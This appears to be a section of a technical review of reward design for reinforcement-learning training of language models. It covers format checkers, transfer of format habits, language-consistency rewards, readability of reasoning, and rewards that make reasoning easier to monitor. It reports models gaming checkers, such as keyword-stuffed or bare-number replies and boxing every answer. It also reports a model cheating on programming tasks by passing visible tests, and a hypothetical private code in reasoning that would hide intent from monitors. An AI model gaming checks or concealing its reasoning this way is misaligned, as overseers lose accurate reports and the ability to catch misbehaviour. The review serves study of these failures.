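Three of the faulty checkers did little harm. Their scores were sometimes wrong, but they usually ranked a better explanation above a worse one, and GRPO mostly depends on the ranking. The researchers measured this before training by giving each checker pairs of prepared explanations with known true scores. The sufficiency check ranked the worse explanation higher 21 per cent of the time. The decision-only check did no better than chance, with ties counted as half a mistake. At the same error rate, checkers that overrated bad explanations did more damage than checkers that underrated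 good ones.

A designer can test a format check by writing a few dozen outputs, including good, padded, empty and wrong ones, and seeing which score highest.

The damage from the sufficiency check averaged 0.218 in the original runs but only 0.017 to 0.096 in ten repeats with other software and settings. Five planned tests failed to explain the difference. In one comparison, starting from a better-trained version of the same model increased the damage from 0.017 to 0.087, so a more capable model may be better at exploiting a faulty checker.

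### Signs that a run is gaming its format check

Moya and colleagues' proof that the training record alone can't reveal accepted errors also limits what these signs can show. In one of their experiments, a model had to replace a string of digits according to a rule, but the checker read only the last two. After training, the checker accepted 99.4 per cent of outputs, and 2.2 per cent were correct. When Moya and colleagues checked a quarter of the accepted outputs properly and used the results to correct the training, 95.2 per cent were correct. Most of the signs below likewise require a second measurement that is not part of the reward:

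- The format score reaches its maximum within a few dozen steps, while accuracy by an independent measure stalls or falls.
- Accuracy rises with an extractor that depends on the format but not with one that doesn't.
- A judge marks more answers correct, but no more of them contain the reference answer.
- Changing the layout of an answer without changing its content changes its score.
- After a long flat period, the score jumps within a few hundred steps, especially if similar runs show no such jump.
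- Many outputs begin with the same words, use the same headings or are empty.
- The model produces more and more of something that the checker does not penalise, such as irrelevant reasons or extra boxes.
- Most groups have identical rewards, although a sample of their outputs contains both good and bad answers.

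## Testing whether a penalty carries over to other tasks

A format reward can work exactly as intended on the training task and still fail elsewhere, either because the behaviour does not appear on other tasks or because it appears where nobody wants it. Suppose a designer trains a model on word problems like the train question, with a reward for the labels "Reasoning" and "Answer". Four tests show what the model has learned:

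| Question | Train on | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Does it hold on new prompts? | Word problems with the two labels | The labels on other word problems that ask for them |
| Does it hold on a new task? | The same | The labels on history questions that ask for them |
| Does it extend to a new format? | The same | Valid JSON on word problems that ask for JSON |
| What happens when no format is requested? | The same | How often the labels appear in ordinary conversation |

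A higher rate is better in the first three tests, while in the fourth the labels should appear no more often than before training. The original model has to answer the same prompts, since it may already follow many of the formats. The designer should grade the content separately, using a method that ignores the labels. With 200 prompts, a rate near 50 per cent is uncertain by about 7 percentage points in either direction.

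Results can differ even between the first two tests. For example, Bin Tarek and Beheshti's penalties removed a larger share of Qwen's faults on the medical exam used in training than on health questions from another benchmark.

### One answer format for every question

A habit can also spread to tasks where it doesn't belong. In *RLAR*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on a mixture of mathematics, programming, translation and conversation. The mixture included 1,500 school problems from GSM8K and 1,500 competition problems from Hendrycks-MATH. They instructed the model to put four hash signs before its answers to the GSM8K problems and to put its answers to the Hendrycks-MATH problems in a box.

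The researchers compared several sources of reward, including three reward models and a set of rules written for each task. For mathematics, the rules checked the final number.

| Reward | GSM8K | Hendrycks-MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 31.99% | 19.80% |
| Reward model SkyLlama | 0.00% | 35.80% |
| Reward model SkyQwen | 0.00% | 67.00% |
| Reward model SeedX | 0.00% | 72.60% |
| Rules for each task | 95.30% | 53.80% |

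Feng and colleagues read the outputs and found that the three models with a score of zero had put their GSM8K answers in boxes. The grading program looked for the hash signs, so it rejected all of those answers.

The scores also rule out a loss of arithmetic ability. A model that had become bad at arithmetic would still get some of GSM8K's 1,319 test questions right, and the same three models improved on Hendrycks-MATH, which is harder. The habit of boxing every answer probably produced part of that improvement too, because the original model's 19.80 per cent on Hendrycks-MATH is low for a model that reached 95.30 per cent on GSM8K after training with rules. Marking the outputs again with an extractor that accepts both formats would separate the effect of boxing from any change in mathematical ability.

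This was a failure of the third kind, even though both formats were in the training data. The reward models apparently gave boxed GSM8K answers good scores, so training gave the policy no incentive to keep the two formats separate. Feng and colleagues call this "format hacking". Varying the prompts did not help because the reward did not change with the prompt.

### What one format teaches about another

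In an older study, *REFF*, Yao, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested the third question directly. They built FormatBench, a benchmark of ten tasks with 24,483 test items and a checking program for each task. They then trained LLaMA-3-8B with a reward of 1 for a valid format and −1 for an invalid one, regardless of content, plus a KL penalty.

They used four tasks for the comparison:

- tagging the names in a sentence;
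- breaking captions into blocks of at most two lines, with at most 42 characters per line;
- translating German into English with prescribed translations for technical terms;
- writing chemical procedures in XDL, a programming language for laboratory robots, so that the program compiles.

Each row of the table shows one model, and each column shows how often its output had a valid format on one task.

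| Trained on | Names | Captions | Translation | XDL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 84.8% | 21.6% | 52.3% | 13.3% |
| Names | 96.7% | 20.7% | 58.5% | 17.6% |
| Captions | 87.6% | 95.0% | 52.0% | 15.0% |
| Translation | 88.8% | 21.6% | 98.2% | 13.0% |
| XDL | 86.2% | 21.4% | 51.0% | 52.6% |
| All four | 99.7% | 100.0% | 97.2% | 14.8% |

Training on one task raised the valid share by an average of 43 points on that task but only 1.5 points on the other three. The model had learned particular formats and almost nothing about following formats in general, though learning one format did not damage the others.

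These models trained on the test prompts, without the answers, so the large gains do not show that the behaviour holds on new prompts. It did hold in a further run, where the model trained on separate prompts for names and captions and then produced a valid format 99.8 per cent of the time on both tests.

In that run, the quality score for names rose from 88.3 to 92.6, while the score for captions fell from 47.3 to 40.9. Supervised fine-tuning on correct examples before the format training raised the caption score to 61.6, but only 75.5 per cent of those captions had a valid format.

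Yao and colleagues did not score the quality of the XDL programs, which would have required expert chemists. In their printed example, the model trained only on XDL wrote a short program that compiled but was unrelated to the procedure in the prompt. Compiling was a poor guide to ability even before training. Falcon-7B-Instruct had the lowest average of the ten models they tested, but 54.5 per cent of its programs compiled, compared with 5.5 per cent of GPT-3.5's.

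### Training on many checkable instructions

Later work trained on dozens of requirements at once. IFEval, the benchmark on which R1-Zero did badly, has 25 kinds of constraint that a program can check, such as a maximum number of sentences. By 2025, even some models with 2 billion parameters scored above 80 per cent on it. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) suspected that models had learned those 25 constraints rather than how to follow constraints in general, so they wrote IFBench, with 58 new constraints, such as writing two statements for every question. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, leading models at the time, scored below 50 per cent.

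The researchers also wrote 29 training constraints, none of which appear in IFBench. They combined these with the IFEval constraints, attached several to each prompt and trained with GRPO, rewarding the model for each constraint it met. The scores of Tülu 3 8B, an open model that had already been through preference training, rose from 81.1 to 92.2 per cent on IFEval and from 25.5 to 44.6 per cent on IFBench. Its score rose from 7.0 to 48.1 per cent on unseen constraints about words, but only from 45.3 to 53.1 per cent on unseen counting constraints.

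This is much more transfer than Yao and colleagues found, and variety is one plausible reason. The two studies used different models and algorithms, so the comparison alone can't establish it, but Pyatkin and colleagues also varied the training data within their own study:

- Training with up to five or six constraints per prompt worked better than training with up to three, although the test prompts never have more than three.
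- When the numbers in the constraints did not overlap between training and testing (for example, a limit of 20 to 40 sentences in training and 1 to 20 in the test), the model did worse than when they came from the same range. A wider range that included the test values worked as well as the same range, and often better.
- Leaving out all the constraints on length or keywords lowered the IFEval score the most. Leaving out those on capital letters or layout made little difference.

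The second result is a reason for caution about the first of the four tests, because a model may appear to have learned the rule "at most N sentences" when it has only learned to handle the values of N in its training data.

*VerIF* (2025) found a similar pattern with five broad types of constraint. Training improved most types in IFEval, including some that were not in the training data, but it improved the trained types more. The reward combined program checks with a language model's judgement of requirements such as style. Without that judgement, the IFEval score fell from 84.5 to 74.7 per cent, even though programs can check everything in IFEval. Rewarding requirements that programs can't check apparently also helped the model meet those they can.

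### Meeting the constraint and neglecting the request

Pyatkin and colleagues also noticed that their trained models prioritized the constraints in a prompt over the request itself. One prompt asked how far a flower shop should cut its prices, and required certain keywords, at least 972 words and some highlighted text. The model repeated the keywords in bold instead of solving the problem, and this degenerate output satisfied the checker.

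Tülu's score also fell from 33.5 to 21.3 on AlpacaEval 2, which compares answers to everyday prompts without added constraints. The benchmark measures preference, not stray formatting, so this result only partly answers the fourth question, but it shows that the training affected prompts that asked for no format. Scores fell by about 1 point on school mathematics and about 2 points on general knowledge.

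To counter this, the researchers added a reward model. A response that met at least one constraint had 1 added to its reward if the reward model scored it above 7, and 0.5 subtracted otherwise. This brought the AlpacaEval score back to 31.6, but the IFBench score was only 30 per cent, so most of the gain on unseen constraints disappeared.

Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, examined the problem in newer models. They asked DeepSeek V4 Pro a question and required the response to include exactly five numbers. The model replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which IFBench counts as a success. Three language model judges gave this reply 2.00 out of 10, compared with 9.33 for the model's answer without the constraint. The frontier models they tested that met more constraints tended to give worse answers.

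They then trained five model configurations, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, on 95,373 prompts with checkable constraints. The average share of IFBench constraints met rose from 27.0 to 44.9 per cent, while average answer quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10.

Some of that fall may be unavoidable. The judges rated each response only as an answer to the request, and an answer that must use every punctuation mark will read oddly to anyone who doesn't know why. But quality also fell by 1.26 points on prompts where the model met the constraint both before and after training. On those prompts, training moved the model away from a better way of complying that it already had.

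Yoon and colleagues explain the failure with Bayes' rule. If x is the request, c the constraint and y the response, then

log p(y | x, c) = log p(c | y, x) + log p(y | x) − log p(c | x)

The last term does not depend on the response. The constraint checker stands in for the first term on the right, but the reward has no substitute for the second, which is how likely the response is given the request alone. An obvious fix is to add a bonus for that likelihood, as estimated by the model from before training. The table shows the results of this fix for Qwen3-1.7B.

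| Reward | Constraints met | Quality | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 22.2% | 3.98 | 485 tokens |
| Constraints only | 41.4% | 2.16 | 152 tokens |
| Constraints and likelihood bonus | 36.8% | 1.91 | 1,677 tokens |
| Constraints and likelihood band (CALIF) | 28.8% | 4.01 | 550 tokens |

The model trained with the direct bonus wrote long, repetitive text. 18 per cent of its token pairs were distinct, down from 71 per cent before training.

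The researchers propose CALIF, which instead rewards responses whose likelihood falls within a band. Before training, the original model answers each prompt once with the constraint and once without it. The average log-likelihood of the constrained answer sets the lower limit of the band, and that of the unconstrained answer sets the upper limit, both measured given the request alone. A response inside the band earns a bonus of 0.1 if it meets any constraint. A response below the band keeps its constraint reward but gets no bonus, and one above the band earns nothing.

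Average perplexity was about 4.5 for the original model's responses, about 370 for responses after training on constraints alone, and about 2 for the repetitive responses. The perplexity band catches both extremes, but it relies on the original model answering the plain request well.

A stronger KL penalty was a poor substitute, because the setting that kept quality at 3.98 raised the share of constraints met only from 22.2 to 23.0 per cent.

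Yoon and colleagues also tested all five configurations on three benchmarks that include criteria a program can't check. Training on constraints alone improved on the original model in 14 of 45 comparisons, while CALIF improved on it in 40. After training on constraints alone, Tülu's format-following carried over to one of these benchmarks, where its format score rose from 51.4 to 55.4, but its scores for vocabulary, meaning and usefulness fell by 4 to 9 points.

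### Structure, garbled text and copying compared

All these studies concern requirements stated in the prompt. The other penalties differ in how much their definitions depend on the task, which affects how far they are likely to carry over to other tasks.

| Penalty | What makes an output faulty | Evidence from other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid structure | Breaking the format the prompt asks for | Direct: little transfer from one format, more from many constraints |
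| Garbled text | Mostly the text itself | Indirect |
| Copying | The overlap with the input, if the task calls for new wording | None in the studies described earlier |

Whether a structure penalty should apply depends on the request, since the same labels can suit one prompt but not another. A model has to learn to choose a format based on the request, but it can earn a reward for a single format without learning this.

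Broken words and endless loops are faults in almost any task, so a penalty for them should carry over best. Reflection words are an exception because they are legitimate in some contexts, and Mellum 2's developers penalised them only where they were not. CALIF provides some indirect support, because its band limits both improbable and repetitive text and its benefits extended to other benchmarks, but those benchmarks measured instruction following, not how often the text was garbled. Clark and colleagues' length penalty also suggests that habits of wording carry over to new contexts, since it led a model to drop "that" from constructions it had not seen in training.

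A penalty on copying is the most doubtful case, because extraction, quotation and code editing require copying. If the penalty carried over too little, the model would still copy in its summaries, and if it carried over too much, the model would reword quotations. A designer who uses this penalty should therefore run the second test both on tasks where copying is wrong and on tasks where it is required.

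### Why varied training may matter

Research on how behaviours spread during training offers a possible explanation for these results. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation, which biologists use to describe evolution. In words, it is

change in a trait's average level = selection + transmission

Selection depends on the covariance between the trait and the reward, so a trait that tends to occur in high-scoring outputs becomes more common even if it didn't cause the high scores. Transmission is any change in the trait that does not come from selection.

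In an experiment that tracked a model's internal activity as it trained on GSM8K, patterns that initially correlated with correct answers became stronger, and those that correlated with wrong answers became weaker. The initial correlation predicted the direction of the change, but not its size or exact course.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026) introduced Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common.

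*Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to examine the effect of variety in training. It hypothesizes that more varied training makes a language model more likely to become reward-seeking, meaning it reasons about what will earn reward, a strategy that can work in many environments. In the mathematical model, the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training has to be for it to dominate. A comment on the paper adds the condition that what a language model learns in one environment must affect its behaviour in others.

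None of this work is about formatting, so applying it to format habits is an inference. Suppose one policy always uses a box and another follows the requested format but makes a mistake 10 per cent of the time. If every training prompt asks for a box, the first policy earns an average format reward of 1.0 and the second earns 0.9, so training favours the fixed habit. If the prompts ask equally often for five formats, including the box, the first earns 0.2 and the second still earns 0.9. Varied formats should favour the policy that follows the request, provided that the checker rejects the wrong format. In Feng and colleagues' experiment, the checker apparently did not reject it, and the fixed habit persisted.

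The same reasoning suggests a risk, because satisfying the checker with as little answer as possible also works across many formats. The replies made of keywords or bare numbers may be examples of this strategy. If so, adding more formats would improve results on the third test without protecting the content, so the reward would also have to cover the answer. Training on prompts that request no format, with a reward for the content and a penalty for unrequested labels, should help with the fourth test.

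A designer could check both inferences by training three copies of the same model for the same number of steps, the first on one format, the second on five and the third on twenty-five. The designer would then run all four tests on each copy and score answer quality separately.

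## Keeping reasoning and explanations readable

Those tests covered the format of the answer, which a user or a program will read. A model also writes text that serves only to earn a reward, such as the reasoning before an answer or a description for another model to use. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* describes training as, in effect, a search for the reasoning that best helps a model reach a high-reward answer. Plain English often helps, because the model learned to reason from human text, but an odd abbreviation that works just as well earns the same reward for a correct answer.

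People read a model's reasoning to check what the model is doing. They can spot a wrong step behind a right answer, or a plan to cheat on a test, only if they can follow the text.

### DeepSeek-R1's language consistency reward

After DeepSeek-R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language when it trained DeepSeek-R1:

language reward = words in the target language / all words in the reasoning

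The developers added this share directly to the other rewards, on both reasoning tasks and general ones. With equal weights, mixing languages increases the total reward only if it raises accuracy by more than it lowers the share. Suppose reasoning that is 80 per cent English gives right answers 65 per cent of the time, and all-English reasoning does so 60 per cent of the time. The average reward is 0.65 + 0.80 = 1.45 for the mixed reasoning and 0.60 + 1.00 = 1.60 for the all-English reasoning, so training favours English despite the lower accuracy.

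*DeepSeek-R1* describes a test of this reward on a 7-billion-parameter model. Without the reward, the model increasingly mixed languages in its reasoning as training went on. The reward kept the language consistent, with about the same accuracy on mathematics and slightly lower accuracy on coding. The developers accepted this loss because people find the result more readable. However, the formula only measures the choice of language, so a string of unrelated English words would receive the full reward.

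### Later measurements of the cost

Later studies, including *When Models Reason in Your Language* (2025), also found that controlling the language of reasoning can lower accuracy. *Think Natively* (2025) describes M-Thinker, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to reason and answer in the language of the question. When the researchers removed the language reward, accuracy rose, but the model responded to every question in English.

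Language rewards don't always reduce performance much. According to *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* (2026), a language reward and a small amount of multilingual data made the reasoning model Magistral much more consistent with minimal loss of performance. *GRPO Beyond English* (2026) compared a reward for reasoning in English with a reward for reasoning in the language of the prompt. In the languages used for training, 90.7 per cent of outputs complied with the first and 94.9 per cent with the second. Reasoning in English was still more accurate, but by a smaller margin than in earlier work that had not trained models at length to reason in other languages.

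The same study found that the habit carried over only partly to new languages. When prompted in a language they had not trained on, models trained in one language with the second reward reasoned in the language of the prompt 35.0 per cent of the time, in the training language 51.0 per cent and in English 9.0 per cent. Many had apparently learned the simpler habit of using a particular language instead of matching the prompt.

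Easy test problems may also make a model's reasoning look more consistent than it is. *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems at four levels of difficulty. Its reasoning stayed consistent in English and Chinese, but in languages such as Arabic, French and Swahili it broke down as the problems got harder.

The downside also depends on how the designer combines the language check with accuracy. *LANG* (2026) gives a reward of 1 only if the answer is right, the format is valid, and both the reasoning and the answer are in the language of the question. *R3S* (2026) sets similar conditions and also checks for repetition, but gives 0.1 to a wrong answer that meets all the other conditions. *Show Your Work in Swahili* (2026) describes a medical model, CURE-Med, whose reward weights correctness at 0.65, language at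 0.30 and format at 0.05, and checks the language of only the final answer.

The table applies these rules to a question in Swahili. Every output has a valid format and a final answer in Swahili, and the first row leaves out DeepSeek's format reward.

| Rule | Right, reasoning in Swahili | Right, reasoning in English | Wrong, reasoning in Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| LANG | 1 | 0 | 0 |
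| R3S | 1 | 0.1 less than a wrong answer in Swahili, so 0 | 0.1 |
| CURE-Med | 1 | 1 | 0.35 |

CURE-Med's reward lets the model reason in English. The R3S rule can instead favor wrong answers over right ones early in training, when a model may solve hard questions only in English. If four rollouts in a group of eight are right but reason in English, and the other four are wrong but reason in Swahili, GRPO gives the right ones an advantage of −1 and the wrong ones +1. Under the first two rules, all eight rollouts get the same reward, so the model learns nothing from the group. A designer can avoid both outcomes by first teaching the model to reason in the target language through supervised fine-tuning.

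### Reasoning that people can't follow

Text that stays in one language can still be hard to read. Sullivan and Koller give a mild example in the style of Anthropic's Claude models: "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land." This means that only owners can merge.

They also relay a more serious finding by Jose, who reported in 2025 that leading reasoning models sometimes write nonsensical passages within otherwise valid reasoning. Removing these passages made the models perform considerably worse, which suggests that the text was useful to them even though people could not read it. The removal itself may also have hurt performance by making the models continue from a broken, unfamiliar sequence.

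*Open weight training practices and implications for CoT* cites gibberish in GPT-5's reasoning as a warning sign, but concludes that models mostly reason in a way people can understand in the situations that matter.

### A definition of language drift and three theorems

Sullivan and Koller define the language drift of a policy π as

LD(π) = average over prompts x of KL(P ‖ π)

KL(P ‖ π) = Σ P(z, y | x) × ln [P(z, y | x) / π(z, y | x)]

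Here z is the reasoning, y is the answer, and P is the probability that people would write that reasoning and answer for the prompt. Drift is 0 if the policy writes what people write, in the same proportions. It grows when the policy rarely writes something that people often write. The KL penalty described earlier measures divergence in the other direction, averaging over the policy's own outputs.

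Their first two theorems show that drift has no upper limit when training rewards only correct answers, but does have one in supervised fine-tuning. To prove the first, they take the reasoning that people are least likely to write for each prompt and follow it with the right answer. A policy can shift gradually towards this output without losing reward, while its drift keeps growing. The third theorem shows that any cap on drift lowers the highest reward a policy can reach, and that some looser cap always allows a higher reward.

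The limit for supervised fine-tuning assumes that the model's fit to its training examples never gets worse. It also depends on the largest ratio between a text's probability in human writing and its probability in the distribution behind the training examples. If the dataset is narrow, some ordinary sentences may have a probability near zero in that distribution, so the limit could be far too high to matter in practice.

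### An experiment with three small models

To see whether drift occurs in practice, Sullivan and Koller trained the base models Llama 3.2 1B, Gemma 3 1B and Qwen2.5 1.5B on the GSM8K school mathematics problems. They trained each model with supervised fine-tuning and, separately, with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, using five random seeds for each method. The reinforcement learning runs used DAPO, a variant of GRPO.

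After answering, the base models went on to invent and solve further questions until they reached the length limit. The grading program read only the last answer, so Sullivan and Koller also counted how often the first of several answers was right. They counted single-answer outputs only under the last answer, so the first two columns can be added.

| Model | First of several answers right, before training | Last answer right, before training | After reinforcement learning | After fine-tuning |
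|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 6% | 2% | 23% | 32% |
| Gemma | 2% | 1% | 12% | 24% |
| Qwen | 41% | 20% | 79% | 63% |

Before reinforcement learning, Qwen could solve about 61 per cent of the problems. Training raised its measured accuracy from 20 to 79 per cent, but about two thirds of that gain came from learning to stop generating. Llama and Gemma could solve few of the problems before training, so most of their improvement had to come from new behaviour.

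The researchers measured how easily other models could follow the reasoning, because they could not measure drift directly without knowing the full distribution of human writing, which nobody knows. They cut off each piece of reasoning at ten points, from 0 to 90 per cent of the way through, and asked three small instruction-trained models to guess the trained model's final answer without seeing the question. A guess counted if it matched that answer, even if the answer was wrong.

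The table compares reinforcement learning with fine-tuning by the area between their scores across the ten points. A negative number means reasoning was harder to follow after reinforcement learning. In the last column, the readers are instead models of the same type, trained the same way but with other random seeds.

| Model | Best versions | Versions with similar accuracy | Best versions, read by models with the same training |
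|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | −0.24 | −0.28 | −0.17 |
| Gemma | −0.17 | −0.18 | −0.09 |
| Qwen | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.56 |

Llama and Gemma became harder to follow, while Qwen did not. Sullivan and Koller conclude that drift arises when a model has to find new behaviour. Drift also seems to go in a different direction each time, since the last column shows that Llama and Gemma models trained with reinforcement learning had more trouble following one another than fine-tuned ones did. A model trained on the same problems may therefore struggle to follow another model's reasoning.

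*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on checked answers can make a model's reasoning more useful for monitoring, and linked the improvement to outputs becoming narrower and more predictable. Training on very hard problems brought negligible gains compared with training on problems of medium difficulty.

The evidence for the role of new behaviour is thin, though, because it comes from one dataset and a contrast between Qwen and two other models, which also differ from Qwen in size and original training. The guessing test also has a weakness, because if reinforcement learning moved the decisive calculation nearer the end, the reasoning would be harder to guess from even if it were in plain English.

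The printed examples are mostly wordy and odd, far from the gibberish in GPT-5's reasoning. In one problem, a groomer charges $100 for a dog, before a 30 per cent discount. After reinforcement learning, Llama called the $100 "the total cost of the dog", which is easy to read but wrong, and still reached the right answer, $70.

### Does readable reasoning have to cost accuracy?

Sullivan and Koller's third theorem proves that capping a model's drift from human language lowers its reward but, as they acknowledge, does not establish by how much. They take the theorem to mean that models must drift further from human language as they improve, which it does not prove.

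The definition of drift also covers more than strange wording. Suppose 90 per cent of the solutions that people write to a problem are right, and a policy writes only human solutions, word for word. If it chooses right solutions more often than people do, its drift rises:

| Share of right solutions | Drift |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0 |
| 99% | 0.14 |
| 99.9% | 0.37 |
| 99.99% | 0.60 |
| 100% | infinite |

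The last policy writes only human text, but its drift is infinite because people sometimes write wrong solutions and it never does. The table also shows that a cap of 0.60 lowers this policy's accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points.

Sullivan and Koller accept that the extra drift in their proof can come entirely from the answers. They reply that on a problem people can't solve, human reasoning would usually lead to wrong answers, so a policy that followed such reasoning with right answers would have changed what the words mean. This is a fair point about copying typical human reasoning, but the policy could instead write a correct solution in clear English, even one that people rarely find. In the proof, any policy that always gives the right answer is optimal, whatever its reasoning looks like.

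In practice, it matters whether a given model can find the readable solution as easily as an unreadable one, and only experiments can settle that. Sullivan and Koller plan to test the third theorem but have not yet done so. They cite DeepSeek's language reward as evidence for it, but that reward reduced performance only slightly, and elsewhere they doubt that mixing languages counts as drift.

### Explanations written for another model

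The same freedom arises when one model writes an explanation and the reward depends on another model's performance. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, built at Anthropic to translate a language model's activations into English. Activations are the lists of numbers the model computes internally as it processes text.

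One model, the verbaliser, receives an activation and writes a short description. A second model, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to reproduce the activation. The verbaliser's basic reward is the negative of the squared error:

reward = −‖activation − reconstruction‖²

The researchers report the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always predicting the average activation. This objective doesn't require the description to be readable or true, so any code that both models can interpret would work.

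The researchers kept the text readable by fine-tuning both models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5 before reinforcement learning and applying a KL penalty during it. The fine-tuning was evidently important, because some early runs without it degenerated into garbled text even as the reconstruction improved. Even after reinforcement learning, the verbaliser still used the short paragraphs and bold headings of the summaries.

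Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for a hidden code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so it seems to depend mainly on the ordinary meaning of the text. Still, writing quality declined steadily during training. In informal tests, removing a logarithm from the reward slowed learning but made the text substantially better written and more coherent at the same level of reconstruction. A detail of the reward unrelated to language can therefore affect readability.

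Readable descriptions can still be false. In Anthropic's system, the verbaliser made many false claims about the text behind an activation, and the rate stayed roughly flat during training. A smaller replication with Qwen2.5 7B did worse. It also included a version initially trained on deliberately false descriptions. A judge model scored the truth of the claims about 1,000 new passages.

| Initial training | Variance explained, before and after reinforcement learning | Claims judged true, before and after |
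|---|---|---|
| Claude's best descriptions | 0.61, 0.70 | 21%, 7.6% |
| False descriptions | 0.33, 0.68 | 0.08%, 0.7% |

Reinforcement learning improved reconstruction for both versions but made the first version's claims less true. The second version ended up almost as good at reconstruction as the first, though almost none of its claims were true. One likely reason is that even its false descriptions usually quoted the last word of the passage correctly, and that word carries much of the information the reconstructor needs. False details can also help if they vary with the passage in a way the reconstructor can learn. The replication used a small model and a fifth of the usual number of documents, so the exact figures may not apply to larger systems.

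Training apparently has to include a specific reward for truthfulness. In a separate experiment with Qwen 3.6 27B, a developer added a reward term for the share of names, numbers and similar details in a description that also appeared in the original passage. Over 800 steps, this share rose from 12 to 42 per cent, while the variance explained stayed at about 0.42. The check is crude because naming fewer things can raise the share, and a false sentence can contain a name from the passage.

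### Rewarding informative reasoning

Penalising the content of a model's reasoning can remove the penalised words without changing the behaviour. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) instead propose rewarding reasoning for how much it reveals about the output that follows. Their reward needs no answer key or judge of the content.

For each prompt, the model produces n rollouts. The algorithm then measures how probable each output is after its own reasoning, and how probable it would be on average after each of the n pieces of reasoning in the group:

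reward = (1 / output length) × ln(probability after its own reasoning / average probability)

Suppose a group has four rollouts and one of them ends in a one-token output. If that output has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2 after the reasoning in each of the other three, the average is 0.35 and the reward is ln(0.8/0.35) = 0.83. If it has a probability of 0.8 in all four cases, the reward is 0, because the reasoning made no difference.

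The model could exploit this reward by inventing a code in which, say, the word "however" signals that it will refuse a request. Anwar and colleagues therefore limit how far the probability of an output after a given piece of reasoning can move from its original value, which discourages the model from changing what the reasoning leads to. They also cap the reward within each group, so that training concentrates on the least informative reasoning and does not reward improvements to the most informative.

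In one test, they first trained GPT-OSS-120B to write shorter reasoning. A judge model scored the reasoning from 0 to 4 for how complete and how understandable it was, and the combined score on difficult science questions fell from 3.79 to 3.48. Training with the new reward recovered 56 per cent of this loss and kept 80 per cent of the reduction in length. On AIME problems, it recovered only 24 per cent of the loss. These changes are small in absolute terms, since the whole loss on the science questions was 0.31 points.

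A second experiment used a Qwen2.5 7B model that often cheated on programming tasks by passing the visible tests without solving the problem. Its reasoning rarely revealed this. A monitor had to identify the cheating from the reasoning alone.

| Training | Cheating | Correct programs | Cheating that the monitor caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
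| New reward, no limit | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| New reward with the limit | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

Without the limit, the monitor caught more of the cheating but also raised many false alarms, and fewer programs were correct. With it, the model cheated less than a third as often as before, although nothing in the reward referred to cheating. Anwar and colleagues found that most of the improvement came from the model switching to a kind of reasoning that had already led it to correct programs.

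Informative reasoning isn't necessarily readable. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, an earlier paper on the same idea, shows that monitoring requires reasoning that carries information about the output, but can still fail if the monitor doesn't extract that information. If the model already uses words in a private way when this training starts, the limit on new codes also helps to preserve that use.

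A model can also exploit the reward in a simpler way, by stating the final answer in its reasoning without giving grounds for it, since such reasoning is still highly informative about the output. The judge's completeness scores suggest that this did not happen on the science questions, but a designer would need to check for it. The reasoning can also get longer. On a set of ethical questions, GPT-OSS-20B's average reasoning grew from 33 to 61 sentences, so a person checking it would have nearly twice as much to read.
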